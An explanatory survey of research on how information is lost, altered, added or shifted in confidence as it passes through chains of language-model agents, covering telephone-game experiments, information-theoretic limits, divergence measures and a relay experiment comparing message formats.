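# Measuring how information is distorted as it passes through chains of language-model agents

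## What happens to information in an agent chain, and what can be measured

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model an instruction and some material, then uses its output as an answer, a message or a command to other software. Developers often connect several agents, so that one searches documents, another summarizes the findings and a third acts on them. In an agent chain, each agent receives the output of the one before it. A hop is one step in the chain, in which an agent reads a message and writes the next. A relay is an agent that passes information on without adding new evidence, or a chain made up of such agents.

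Suppose a company is moving its customer records to a new database. The project report gives a deadline of 14 March, names Dana Ruiz as the owner, and includes a rough guess that the chance of delay is 70%. An intake agent reads the report and writes notes. A summariser turns the notes into a short message. A decider, which never sees the report, reads the message and chooses whether to pay for another month of the old system.

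If the summariser garbles something, the decider has nothing to check it against, and the fault may not show until much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of a fault and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and software then acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often chains fail.

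Psychologists studied such chains long before language models existed. Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932. One person read a text and wrote down what they recalled, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) recount in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that the texts were reduced to their gist and came to resemble what the participants already knew. English readers of Native American folk tales dropped the supernatural events or replaced them with familiar ones. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's 1947 studies of rumour largely supported Bartlett's findings, but the method then lost popularity until a revival around 2000. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, because a bias too small to matter in one output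 can grow when outputs become inputs. Language models also suit the method better than people do, because an experimenter can run the same chain a hundred times with agents that have no memory of the previous run.

### Four kinds of distortion

Distortion means any difference between what went in and what is found later. In the database example it can take four forms.

A fact can be lost, as when the summariser leaves out Ruiz's name. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news article about library renovations through 100 hops and tracked 26 pieces of information. On average, 8.8 (34%) reached the end. The city's name survived in every run, but half of the hedges were gone after one hop.

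A fact can also be altered, as when 14 March becomes 14 May. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeatedly translate a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version after ten round trips, a bus received the fine, which was now in dollars. After a hundred, a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

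The same chain also added a claim. By the fiftieth round trip, the account of the road included an explosion. Chains of people add claims too. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) asked chains of up to ten people to talk to one another about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units of information, of which three reached the last position, all distorted. Participants introduced seven new units along the way, and two of those reached the end.

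Finally, the probability an agent assigns to a claim can shift even when every stated fact is passed on correctly. Suppose the summariser keeps the date, the name and the 70%, but writes that the team "calculated" the figure, where the report called it a rough guess. The decider might then put the chance of delay at 75%, instead of the 60% it would have given on the original wording (both numbers are invented for illustration). In this literature, an agent's "belief" means only the probability it assigns to a claim, as inferred from its answers, and implies nothing about inner experience.

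A chain of agents can make a text sound more certain or less certain, depending on how certain it sounded at the start. In the library article the hedges disappeared early, and Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the result as certainty inflation. But they also ran ten texts about artificial sweeteners that conveyed the same facts in wording from very tentative to absolute. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops the tentative texts had become firmer and the emphatic ones milder, and all scored near 4.4. The scale rates only wording, so how much a change in wording shifts the next agent's belief has to be measured separately.

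Information about an agent's certainty can also be lost because the message has no place for it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent unsure which of two search queries to send and an agent sure of its choice may send the same query, so the next agent can't tell whether the first had doubts. A confidence label helps, but it can be too coarse. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) prompts the first of two agents to mark its answer as high-confidence if it is more likely right than wrong, which gives 51% and 99% the same mark. The prompts also call for a written account of what could be wrong, and any finer differences in confidence have to be conveyed there.

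The four forms are different events, so a measure built for one can fail to detect another. Suppose an experimenter checks the summariser's message by asking when the deadline is, who the owner is, and what the estimated chance of delay is.

| Message that reaches the decider | What happened | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Due 14 March. Rough guess: 70% chance of delay. | The owner is lost | 2 of 3 |
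| Due 14 May, owner Dana Ruiz. Rough guess: 70% chance of delay. | The deadline is altered | 2 of 3 |
| Due 14 March, owner Dana Ruiz. Rough guess: 70% chance of delay. The supplier has already missed a delivery. | A claim is added | 3 of 3 |
| Due 14 March, owner Dana Ruiz. The team calculated a 70% chance of delay. | The decider's belief may shift | 3 of 3 |

The score counts a missing name and a wrong date the same, although the wrong date is probably worse. Inventing a delivery problem does not lower the score at all.

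Published results show the same blind spots. In the library experiment, about two thirds of the tracked information disappeared, yet the similarity between the final text and the original, computed from numerical representations of their meaning, was still about 0.78. Someone who saw only the similarity figure would conclude that the message had held up fairly well. Searching for the original words can miss errors in how those words are connected. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent project briefs through six hops and scored them both by searching for the exact wording of each fact and by having a strong model answer questions from the message. When a weak model relayed the briefs, the question score was 3 to 5 points below the word-search score in three of five message formats. This was probably because names and numbers were still in the text but attached to the wrong things,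 as in "Tell Dana Ruiz by 14 March", which contains the owner's name and the deadline date but identifies neither correctly.

An agent's stance can change with almost no sign of the cause in what it writes. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three commercial models judged in turn whether voters should recall a Taiwanese official, each passing on only its stance and a reason. Some of the agents also saw slanted social-media comments. The comments shifted those agents' stances, but the agents almost never repeated the claims in them, so an auditor reading the transcripts would have found little sign of the influence. The reverse can happen when people retell stories. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* found that stories kept their level of surprise even where the facts had changed.

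### The choices behind a measurement

Any number for distortion depends on the reference point, which is what the experimenter compares the later message with. It can be the true facts, the original text, the message at the previous hop, or a matched chain that is identical except for one deliberate change. The choice can reverse the result. If the project report has the wrong deadline, a summariser that copies it exactly scores perfectly against the report and badly against the truth. Zeng avoided this ambiguity by generating each brief from a list of twelve made-up facts, so the text matched the facts at the start. Mohamed and colleagues used real documents and assumed that the originals were correct. Beliefs may have no true value to compare with, so *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* used the stance each model reached from the evidence alone as its reference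 point.

An experimenter must also choose what to measure at each hop. Fact recall is the share of the original facts that someone can still recover from a later message. It detects omissions, but misses the distortions shown in the table above. In a fact-checking score of the type Mohamed and colleagues used, a judge model splits the new text into single claims and checks each against the original. This detects unsupported claims, such as the explosion on the road, but is weak on omissions, since a message that kept one true sentence and dropped the rest could still score well. Measuring an agent's belief takes a further step, such as asking for a number or sampling many answers.

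The scoring rule determines which errors can cancel each other out. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated three separate probabilities for each unit of information at each position: that it disappears, that it is created, and that it is distorted. If they had counted only the total number of units, a speaker who forgot three and invented three would have appeared to make no errors. For beliefs, the score may be a difference in percentage points or a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

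Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same chain run twice gives two different sets of messages even when nobody has changed anything. The size of that ordinary difference is the noise floor, and an effect smaller than it is hard to tell from chance. Experimenters have spent their runs in quite different ways:

- Ghafouri and Ferrara ran one library article 100 times with one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. This pins down how much the fate of that article varies, and leaves open whether another article would fare the same.
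- Zeng ran 100 different briefs once per format with the strong model. The average covers more texts, although all of them came from templates, and variation between briefs cannot be told apart from variation between runs.
- Perez and colleagues took 20 texts with five runs of each, and repeated the work with 100 texts as a check.

### Change at one hop and change since the start

Suppose each agent keeps a share $r$ of the facts it receives, and lost facts never return. After $n$ hops, the share left is $r^n$. Even when each agent keeps 97%, six agents in a row keep about 83% of the original facts, and twenty keep about 54%. Distortion that builds up like this over successive hops is called drift.

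Real chains seldom lose information at a constant rate. If the library article had done so and still ended at 34% after 100 hops, each hop would have kept about 98.9%, and roughly 21 of the 26 pieces would have been left after hop 20. Instead, about two thirds had gone by then, and the number settled at around nine. An average loss of about 1% per hop therefore describes the chain poorly, because nearly all the loss happened in the early hops. The human chains were similar. A unit had a high chance of disappearing at the first two positions and a steady chance of about 0.2 afterwards.

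The number of hops tested affects how systems compare. With the weak model, Zeng found that briefs written in JSON, a rigid format with named fields, ranked fourth of five formats after one hop and second after six. Converting the brief into JSON lost a good deal of information, but the JSON messages then changed little. Ordinary prose, written under an instruction to keep every fact exact, ranked first both times. Its lead over JSON shrank from about 16 points to about 6, so a test that stopped after one hop would have badly underrated JSON.

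Changes can also cancel out. If the report implies a 70% chance of delay, the intake agent's notes imply 80%, and the summariser's message returns to 70%, comparing that message with the report shows no change, while comparing hop by hop shows two shifts of ten points. Hop-by-hop comparison can miss gradual change, because a shift of one point per hop may be too small to distinguish from noise and still add up to twenty points after twenty hops. Mohamed and colleagues compared every version with the original and also calculated the average change per round trip, which guards against some of these errors. However, an experimenter needs the intermediate messages to locate where the distortion happened.

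### Copying and transforming

So far every missing fact has counted as a fault, which is right for a relay. But the summariser in the database example is supposed to leave things out.

How much information survives depends heavily on the instruction given to the agents. Zeng told each agent to re-issue the complete brief, and with a strong model at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable after six hops in every format. Ghafouri and Ferrara told each agent to "share the important parts" of what it had received, and the article shrank from about 195 words to about 50. Some of the 66% that disappeared was therefore left out because the agents followed their instruction, so 66% is not the rate at which models fail to copy. The gap between the two results cannot be attributed to the instruction alone, because the experiments also used different models, texts and chain lengths.

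Zeng argues that severe loss needs either a weak relay or a stage that must transform the content. In one experiment that partly supports this, each agent had to analyse which element of the brief was most urgent before passing the whole brief on, and recall changed by less than two points. The extra work did not by itself cause loss, at least for the strong model. However, no agent had to shorten the brief, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a strong model must choose what to drop.

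Perez and colleagues varied the task, telling agents to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Texts converged more strongly on a common end state under the looser tasks, whatever the starting text. An agent that invents a new plot has made an error if it was told to rephrase the text, but has followed its instructions if it was told to take inspiration from it.

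A stage that selects information should be judged by whether the next agent still has what it needs. If the decider only has to approve or refuse another month of the old system, the summariser was right to cut Ruiz's name, because it makes no difference to the decision. If the decider must also warn the owner, it can't complete the task without the name. Fact recall is the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to decide before running the chain which facts the next stage needs.

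## The theory of communication loss

Probability theory can define precisely whether a message keeps what the next agent needs. Let $Y$ be the unknown answer to that agent's question, such as whether the migration in the database example will finish late. A reader of the project report can work out a posterior for $Y$, which is the probability of each possible answer given the report. A reader of the summariser's message can do the same from the message. If the two posteriors always agree, the message has lost nothing relevant to $Y$, even if it leaves out many facts.

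Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, turned this idea into theorems about networks of agents. These theorems are from the first version, dated March 2026. The October 2026 revision uses a different model, in which a coordinator can reread source records.

### Why a relay chain cannot beat its own evidence

Let $E$ be the original evidence, and suppose that no agent in the chain looks anything up, runs a test or asks a person. Ao and colleagues compare the chain with one ideal decision maker, who reads $E$, calculates every probability correctly and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. A loss here is any bounded numerical penalty for choosing badly. The argument has four steps:

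1. Each agent's output depends only on what the agent received and on the random element in its choice of words. Tracing the outputs back, the chain's final action depends only on $E$ and some random numbers.
2. The random numbers reveal nothing about $Y$ to someone who already has $E$, any more than dice would.
3. The ideal decision maker could therefore imitate the chain by reading $E$, drawing random numbers and taking whatever action the chain would have taken. The expected loss would be exactly the same.
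4. Imitation is only one of the strategies available. Choosing the best action for each possible $E$ can't do worse, and will usually do better.

The result covers any finite network without loops, so an arrangement of specialists, critics and managers has the same limit as a simple chain. An executable test or an outside check can lower the best achievable loss because it adds evidence, while a critic that only rereads the last message can't.

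The "no new evidence" condition is strict and hard to guarantee in a chain that mixes models. Suppose the summariser's model learned in training that this supplier usually delivers late, and the decider's model did not. The summariser could then add information that was in neither the report nor the decider's model. The limit would still hold, but only when the comparison is with an ideal decision maker who also has that knowledge.

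*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar limit from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If an agent produces a message $M$ from a context $C$, then

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting a context can preserve its information about the answer or lose some of it, but can't add to it.

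Real single agents fall short of the ideal one. According to *PACE* (2026), the inequality predicts a win for the single agent in practice if both systems have the same total reasoning budget and the single agent's reasoning doesn't deteriorate as its context gets longer. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) tested what happens when it does deteriorate, using a task in which agents reconciled a ledger one transaction at a time. A single agent made more errors as its context filled up, while a team of agents with fresh contexts lost something at every handover. From separate measurements of these two effects, Anchan and Sen predicted that five-step agents working in sequence would overtake the single agent at about 10 transactions. The sequence did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they didn't test the predicted crossing point or anything else below 20, and the evidence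 comes from one task and one model.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ideal decision maker has no limit on how much it can read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account, defining information as what a reader with limited computing power can extract. Under that definition, processing can create information, which violates the data processing inequality. A decision maker with a short attention span may do better with a clear summary than with the full report, even though the report contains everything in the summary.

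### What a message costs

To measure the loss, an experimenter needs a way to score probability forecasts. The log loss penalty is $-\ln q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the true answer. Natural logarithms give units called nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for the true answer, 0 for the others), summed over all answers. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

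Every proper rule comes with its own divergence, as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sets out. If $p$ is the correct distribution and someone reports $q$ instead, the divergence is the average extra penalty:

$$D_s(p,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\big[s(q,y)-s(p,y)\big].$$

The main theorem of Ao and colleagues follows from this definition. Write $\pi_E$ for the posterior given the evidence and $\pi_M$ for the posterior given the message. Because the rule is proper, the best report for someone holding $E$ is $\pi_E$, and the best report for someone holding only $M$ is $\pi_M$. Now take one particular piece of evidence and the message an agent wrote from it. The message adds nothing about $Y$ once the evidence is known, so the correct probabilities are still $\pi_E$. The reader of the message pays $D_s(\pi_E,\pi_M)$ more, on average, than the reader of the evidence. Averaging over all the evidence that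 could arise and all the messages an agent could write gives

$$V(M)-V(E)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_s(\pi_E,\pi_M)\big]\ge 0,$$

where $V$ is the lowest expected loss that any reader can achieve with the information in brackets. The cost of a message is the expected divergence between the posteriors before and after it.

With log loss, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

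The expected cost then also equals the conditional mutual information $I(Y;E\mid M)$, which is how much more a reader of the message would learn about $Y$ from seeing the original evidence. With the Brier score, the cost is the expected squared difference between the two posteriors, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi_E-\pi_M\rVert^2$.

For a serial chain in which $M_0$ is the evidence and $M_L$ is the last message, the log-loss costs add up:

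$$V(M_L)-V(M_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{L} I(Y;M_{k-1}\mid M_k).$$

Each term is the difference between the best achievable losses before and after one hop, so the intermediate values cancel when the terms are added. They also cancel for the Brier score. No term can be negative, so a later agent can't undo an earlier loss. Stated beliefs, by contrast, can shift at one hop and back at the next. The formula requires each agent to see only the previous message. If the decider can open the original report, it can recover what the intake agent dropped, and the sum no longer gives the total loss.

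### Two noisy hops

Suppose the migration is equally likely to finish on time or late, and a progress check gives the right answer 90% of the time. The intake agent passes on the result but flips it 10% of the time. The summariser does the same to what it receives.

Someone who sees the check itself should assign probability 0.90 to the outcome it indicates. The intake agent's notes are right when the check and the agent are both right or both wrong, which has probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. By the same reasoning, the summariser's message is right with probability $0.82\times0.9+0.18\times0.1=0.756$.

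| What the reader has | Correct posterior | Best expected log loss (nats) | Rise | Best expected Brier score | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress check | 0.90 | 0.325 | | 0.180 | |
| Intake agent's notes | 0.82 | 0.471 | 0.146 | 0.295 | 0.115 |
| Summariser's message | 0.756 | 0.556 | 0.084 | 0.369 | 0.074 |

(The rises come from unrounded values.)

The theorem defines the loss at the first hop as an average over runs, including those in which the intake agent flips the result. In nine runs out of ten, the notes agree with the check, the reader's belief falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and the KL divergence is only 0.025 nats. In the tenth, the reader puts 0.82 on an outcome that the check had made only 10% likely, and the divergence is 1.238 nats. These rare runs account for about 85% of the expected loss and make it almost six times the 0.025 nats found in the other runs. An experimenter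 who averages the beliefs before comparing them would therefore miss most of the loss.

The two agents are equally unreliable, but the summariser loses less information because less is left when the message reaches it. With no evidence, the best expected log loss would be $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. The progress check lowers that by 0.368 nats, and after two hops little more than a third of the reduction remains. However long the chain becomes, it can't lose more than 0.368 nats of information in total. A smaller loss at each successive hop is therefore not evidence that later agents are more careful.

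### The choice of divergence

Many experimenters compare beliefs with measures other than KL. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|.$$

With two possible outcomes, it is simply the shift in percentage points divided by 100. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$ and averages the results:

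$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

Unlike KL, it is the same in both directions, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$.

The choice makes a large difference near certainty. Suppose one agent's belief falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and another's from 0.99 to 0.89.

| Measure | 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.99 to 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Squared difference (two-class Brier) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
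| KL, earlier belief first | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| KL, later belief first | 0.020 | 0.169 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.005 | 0.026 |

The logarithmic measures respond to ratios of probabilities. When a belief falls from 0.99 to 0.89, the probability of the other outcome rises elevenfold, from 1% to 11%. When a belief falls from 0.50 to 0.40, that probability rises by only a fifth, from 50% to 60%. Whether the first change should count as a larger loss depends on the decision. It could matter far more than the second to an agent deciding whether to shut down a reactor, but it might not to an agent betting small sums at even odds.

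The choice of measure can also change which relay looks worse. If one relay moves a belief from 0.50 to 0.35 and another moves a belief from 0.99 to 0.89, the first is more damaging by total variation (0.15 against 0.10), but the second is more damaging by KL (0.081 against 0.047).

For KL, the experimenter must also choose a direction. The theorem puts the earlier posterior first, since in a relay the earlier reader has the better information. Reversing the order would make sense if the later agent had received new evidence and the earlier belief was in error. The divergence becomes infinite if an agent goes from 99% to 100%, because the agent has then given no probability to an outcome that could still happen. A single rounded-up answer can therefore dominate an average. Experimenters can set a cap, but the result then depends partly on the cap.

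Total variation and Jensen–Shannon avoid infinite values, but they don't measure excess loss under a proper scoring rule. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that with two outcomes, this loss is always a Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL and the squared difference but not total variation or Jensen–Shannon. An experimenter can use these two to detect that a belief has changed, but not to measure how much worse a forecast got under any such rule.

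### Information lost and information misused

We have assumed so far that every reader knows how unreliable each relay is and adjusts for it optimally. A language model may do neither.

If the decider in the noisy chain treats the summariser's message as if it were the progress check itself and reports 0.90, its expected log loss is 0.64 nats, up from 0.33 for someone who saw the check. Of that 0.32 rise, 0.23 comes from information that the relays destroyed and no reader could recover, and the other 0.09 comes from the decider's overconfidence. After a third hop with the same error rate, a decider who still reported 0.90 would have an expected loss of 0.75 nats, more than the 0.69 it would have if it ignored the message and reported 0.50.

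The stated confidence stays at 0.90 throughout this example, so an experimenter who tracked only confidence along the chain would find no distortion. The theorem's divergence compares the posteriors that readers *should* hold, so an experimenter who substitutes models' reported beliefs measures a different quantity.

The theory gives one way to recognise misuse. The correct posterior after a message is the average of the posteriors that could have led to that message. Averaging pulls beliefs together, so a correct reader of a lossy relay becomes less certain across many cases, though certainty can rise in a single run. If the agents in a relay chain become more certain on average over a representative set of cases, and nobody has added evidence, at least one of them is misreading what it receives or was too cautious to begin with.

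In their revised paper, Ao and colleagues write an actual planner's risk as $V(H)+e(H)$, where $H$ is all the information available to the planner, $V(H)$ is the lowest risk that $H$ allows, and $e(H)$ is the extra risk from using $H$ badly. More careful thought can reduce $e(H)$, but only further evidence can reduce $V(H)$. In eight small scheduling cases, a planner and a reviewer who both worked from the same reports each got five right. Both had made the best possible use of the reports, so their errors came from $V(H)$. A reviewer who could open the source records got all eight right.

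Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, built tasks in which they could calculate the two parts separately. In one illustration, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each correctly gives a 50% probability that they match. The agents lose the full $\ln 2$ nats if they exchange only these probabilities, but nothing if they exchange the connector types. This is not a relay, because the agents hold different pieces of evidence, but the same formula gives the information lost through the message.

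To test the formula, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit code whose digits were informative only together. In nine settings with different theoretical losses, they combined the agents' reported probabilities by the correct rule and compared the result with the same model's forecast from all the evidence. With Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, the measured loss was within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss in every setting. The gaps were larger with the 9-billion-parameter version because it made errors in estimating its own probabilities and in reading the full evidence. The formula therefore predicts real performance better when the models come close to ideal reasoning.

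Chu and Shen also isolated misuse. They sent the 27B model a compressed lookup table with 1,024 entries, along with the entry to look up. The model received the whole table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25 correctly. A score based only on final answers would have counted the three errors as communication failures, and an engineer might then have sent longer messages, which would not have helped.

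Forecasting researchers have long made a similar distinction. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that proper scores split into a part for resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, and a part for reliability, which is how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the noisy chain, an engineer with enough records could repair the decider's reliability by reading each forecast of 0.90 as 0.756, but this would not restore the resolution that the relays destroyed.

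An experimenter can separate loss from misuse this exactly only by knowing the task's true probabilities. Nobody knows the correct posterior for an ordinary news article or project report. When Ao and colleagues tested relays on multiple-choice questions, they used the models' own output distributions as a stand-in, so the resulting figures can include both loss and misuse.

### Linear growth in tool-using agents

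The theory of Ao and colleagues does not quantify the loss at each hop, which depends on the agents. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) study how error accumulates when one agent makes a series of calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software and data. They report that cumulative distortion grows linearly with the number of calls, and that their analysis rules out exponential growth.

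Their score for step $t$ combines two comparisons between the agent's response and a reference:

$$\Delta_t=(1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{set}}+\lambda\,d_{\text{emb}}.$$

The term $d_{\text{set}}$ is one minus the weighted share of facts that the two have in common, out of all the facts found in either. It therefore penalises both omissions and additions. The term $d_{\text{emb}}$ measures how far apart the texts are when a separate model converts them into numerical vectors that represent their meaning. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance: at 0 only the facts count, and at 1 only the vectors do. Each step scores between 0 and 1, and the cumulative distortion after $T$ steps is the sum

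$$D(T)=\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_T.$$

Fan and colleagues study how far this sum strays from its expected value by tracking, at every step, the best forecast of the final sum given everything so far. These forecasts form a martingale, meaning the next forecast is on average equal to the current one. They assume that a change at one step affects later steps by an amount that shrinks geometrically, so no single step can move the forecast by more than a fixed amount. Azuma's inequality then implies that, with high probability, the sum will exceed its expected value by no more than a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$.

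None of this establishes that the expected total follows a straight line. No step can score more than 1, so the total can't exceed $T$ and can't grow exponentially, even if every answer is nonsense. Any process with a constant average score per step also produces a straight line. An agent would give the same graph if it answered sixty unrelated questions equally badly, with no error passing from one to the next.

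Empirically, the score per step stayed roughly constant. Fan and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, small models from 2023 and 2024, with $\lambda=0.5$. After 10 calls, the average totals were 5.26, 4.92 and 5.33. In separate runs of 60 calls, they were 31.85, 30.37 and 31.99. That is about 0.5 per step at both lengths, so later answers were hardly worse than earlier ones. The finding is limited because the 60-call figures come from six chains per setting, and because the tools were cached, so each call gave the agent clean data. Agents in a relay don't get clean data at each step, and an error at one hop becomes the input to the next.

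The $\sqrt{T}$ bound is too loose to be of much use at these lengths. With the paper's worst-case constants, it allows a deviation of about 34 after 10 calls, when the total can't exceed 10, and about 82 after 60 calls, when the total can't exceed 60. The limits drawn on the paper's graphs are much tighter because they use a smaller constant, calculated for one assumed pattern of decay. Fan and colleagues report that fewer than 7% of chains crossed these limits in any group of experiments, which is a useful check but separate from the theorem.

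The distortion score depends heavily on $\lambda$. Fan and colleagues report that "semantic weighting reduces distortion by 80%". In Mistral's 30-call runs, the total was 27.06 with $\lambda=0$ and 5.07 with $\lambda=1$. Changing $\lambda$ affects only the scoring, so it doesn't make the responses more accurate. The baseline of about 0.5 per step is close to the midpoint between a fact score of 0.90 and a vector score of 0.17, and a different $\lambda$ would have given a different rate of distortion.

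Even the fact score may partly measure wording. The software treats phrases of two or more words built around a noun as facts, and in its own tests the expected fact distance for a paraphrase with the same meaning is non-zero. It is also unclear what the responses were compared with. The main text describes the reference as the ground truth, while the appendix describes it as a response generated with little randomness. If the reference was a generated response, an error that appeared in both responses would count as no distortion. When Fan and colleagues raised the noise level in the tools' outputs from 0 to 0.2, Mistral's 30-call total rose only from 15.89 to 15.96. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also happen if the score barely responds to wrong information.

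Their advice to check the agent against an authoritative source about every nine steps also comes from the model's settings. They assume that one step's influence on later steps shrinks by a factor of 0.7 each time, and $0.7^9$ is the first power below their chosen threshold of 5%. The fitted factor was close to 0.7, but the experimenters had built that level of dependence into the questions. An agent with a different workload could need checks much more or less often. To find out, an engineer would do better to plot the score at each step than the running total, because a total of non-negative scores cannot fall, even when the agent's answers improve.

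## Experiments that count which facts survive

In the six-hop relay study, Zeng generated each brief from invented facts, so every later message can be checked against a known list. This avoids the uncertainty in Fan and colleagues' study about what the responses were compared with. Zeng varied the message format and the relay model but kept the grading the same.

### A relay with twelve known facts

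A program generates twelve facts about a software migration, an incident or a shipment and fits them into a template. A software brief, for example, names the ticket's owner and reviewer, gives a deadline, port numbers and a budget, and forbids the team to roll back the database schema. The first agent rewrites the brief in an assigned format. Five more agents then rewrite it in turn, each seeing only the message before it. Zeng compared five formats:

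- free prose, with no further instructions
- precise prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exact
- JSON with six fixed fields (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions)
- triples, which are lines such as "ticket | owner | Dana Ruiz"
- key-value lines, such as "ticket_owner: Dana Ruiz", with no fixed set of labels

The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash, a commercial model. The weak one was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters and ran on a home graphics card. In each format, 100 briefs went through the strong relay and 50 through the weak one.

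The facts have to be synthetic because a grader model may already know real ones. If a message about a famous event has lost the date, the grader could supply it from its training data and give the message credit for information it no longer contains. It can't do this with an invented port number. The list of facts also serves as an answer key, so no other model has to judge which answers are correct.

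The strong model graded every message, including those from the weak relay. It saw only the message and twelve questions, and was told to answer "unknown" if the message didn't contain the answer. A program then compared its answers with the list. If each relay model had graded its own chain, a low score for the weak one could have come from poor reading instead of poor relaying.

A fixed grader can still make mistakes. Zeng didn't have it answer the questions using the original briefs, so the grader's misreading of an awkward format may account for some of the apparent loss at the first hop. Its high scores on the strong relay's messages show that it can read all five formats when the messages are well formed, but it may have more trouble with garbled ones. The grader was also the same model as the strong relay, and it may read its own phrasing more accurately than another model's.

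### Two scores for the same message

Zeng uses two scores. Question-answering recall is the share of the twelve questions that the grader answers correctly. String recall is the share of facts whose original wording still appears in the message, which a program can calculate without a model.

String recall penalises harmless rewording. If "do not roll back the schema" becomes "schema_rollback: forbidden", the fact has survived in different words. After six hops through the strong relay, key-value messages scored 8.3 points lower on string recall than on question answering, and triples scored 4.0 points lower. The key-value format would seem to have lost about 11% of the facts if judged by string recall alone, but the grader could still recover all but 3%.

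String recall overstates how much information survives when a relay keeps the right names but swaps their roles. Such errors probably explain why JSON messages from the weak relay ended at 0.800 on string recall but only 0.753 on question answering.

The two kinds of error can cancel out in an average. Precise prose from the weak relay scored 0.815 on string recall and 0.817 on question answering. The scores could be this close because both methods judged nearly every fact correctly, or because reworded facts and swapped facts were about equally common. Comparing the scores fact by fact would show which explanation is right.

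Question answering can overstate how much of a message the next agent can use when that agent is weaker than the grader. A strong grader may work out who owns the ticket from a muddled message, while a small model reading the same message gets it wrong.

### Loss at the first encoding and drift afterwards

With the strong relay, almost nothing was lost. Precise prose ended at 1.000, JSON at 0.998 and key-value at about 0.973. The key-value messages lost 2.7 points by the first hop and none afterward, so the loss came from converting the brief into that format. Only free prose kept declining, by just 0.4 points between the first hop and the sixth.

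The weak relay lost far more, with question-answering recall after six hops ranging from 0.612 for triples to 0.817 for precise prose. The table shows how much each format lost after the first hop, with the string scores for comparison.

| Format (weak relay) | Question answering: points lost, hops 1 to 6 | String recall after hop 1 | String recall after hop 6 | String recall: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
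| Precise prose | 14.5 | 0.947 | 0.815 | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 21.8 | 0.873 | 0.707 | 16.6 |
| JSON | 4.7 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 4.2 |
| Triples | 20.7 | 0.830 | 0.645 | 18.5 |
| Key-value | 14.2 | 0.725 | 0.593 | 13.2 |

On question answering, JSON had fallen to 0.800 after the first hop, compared with 0.962 for precise prose. Precise prose then lost three times as much as JSON over the later hops.

Two results count against the explanation that JSON seems stable only because it had already lost the fragile facts. The key-value format started slightly lower than JSON, at 0.765, and still lost 14.2 points. Zeng also found that, of the facts that were correct after the first hop, JSON kept 94% to the sixth, while the other formats kept between 74% and 85%.

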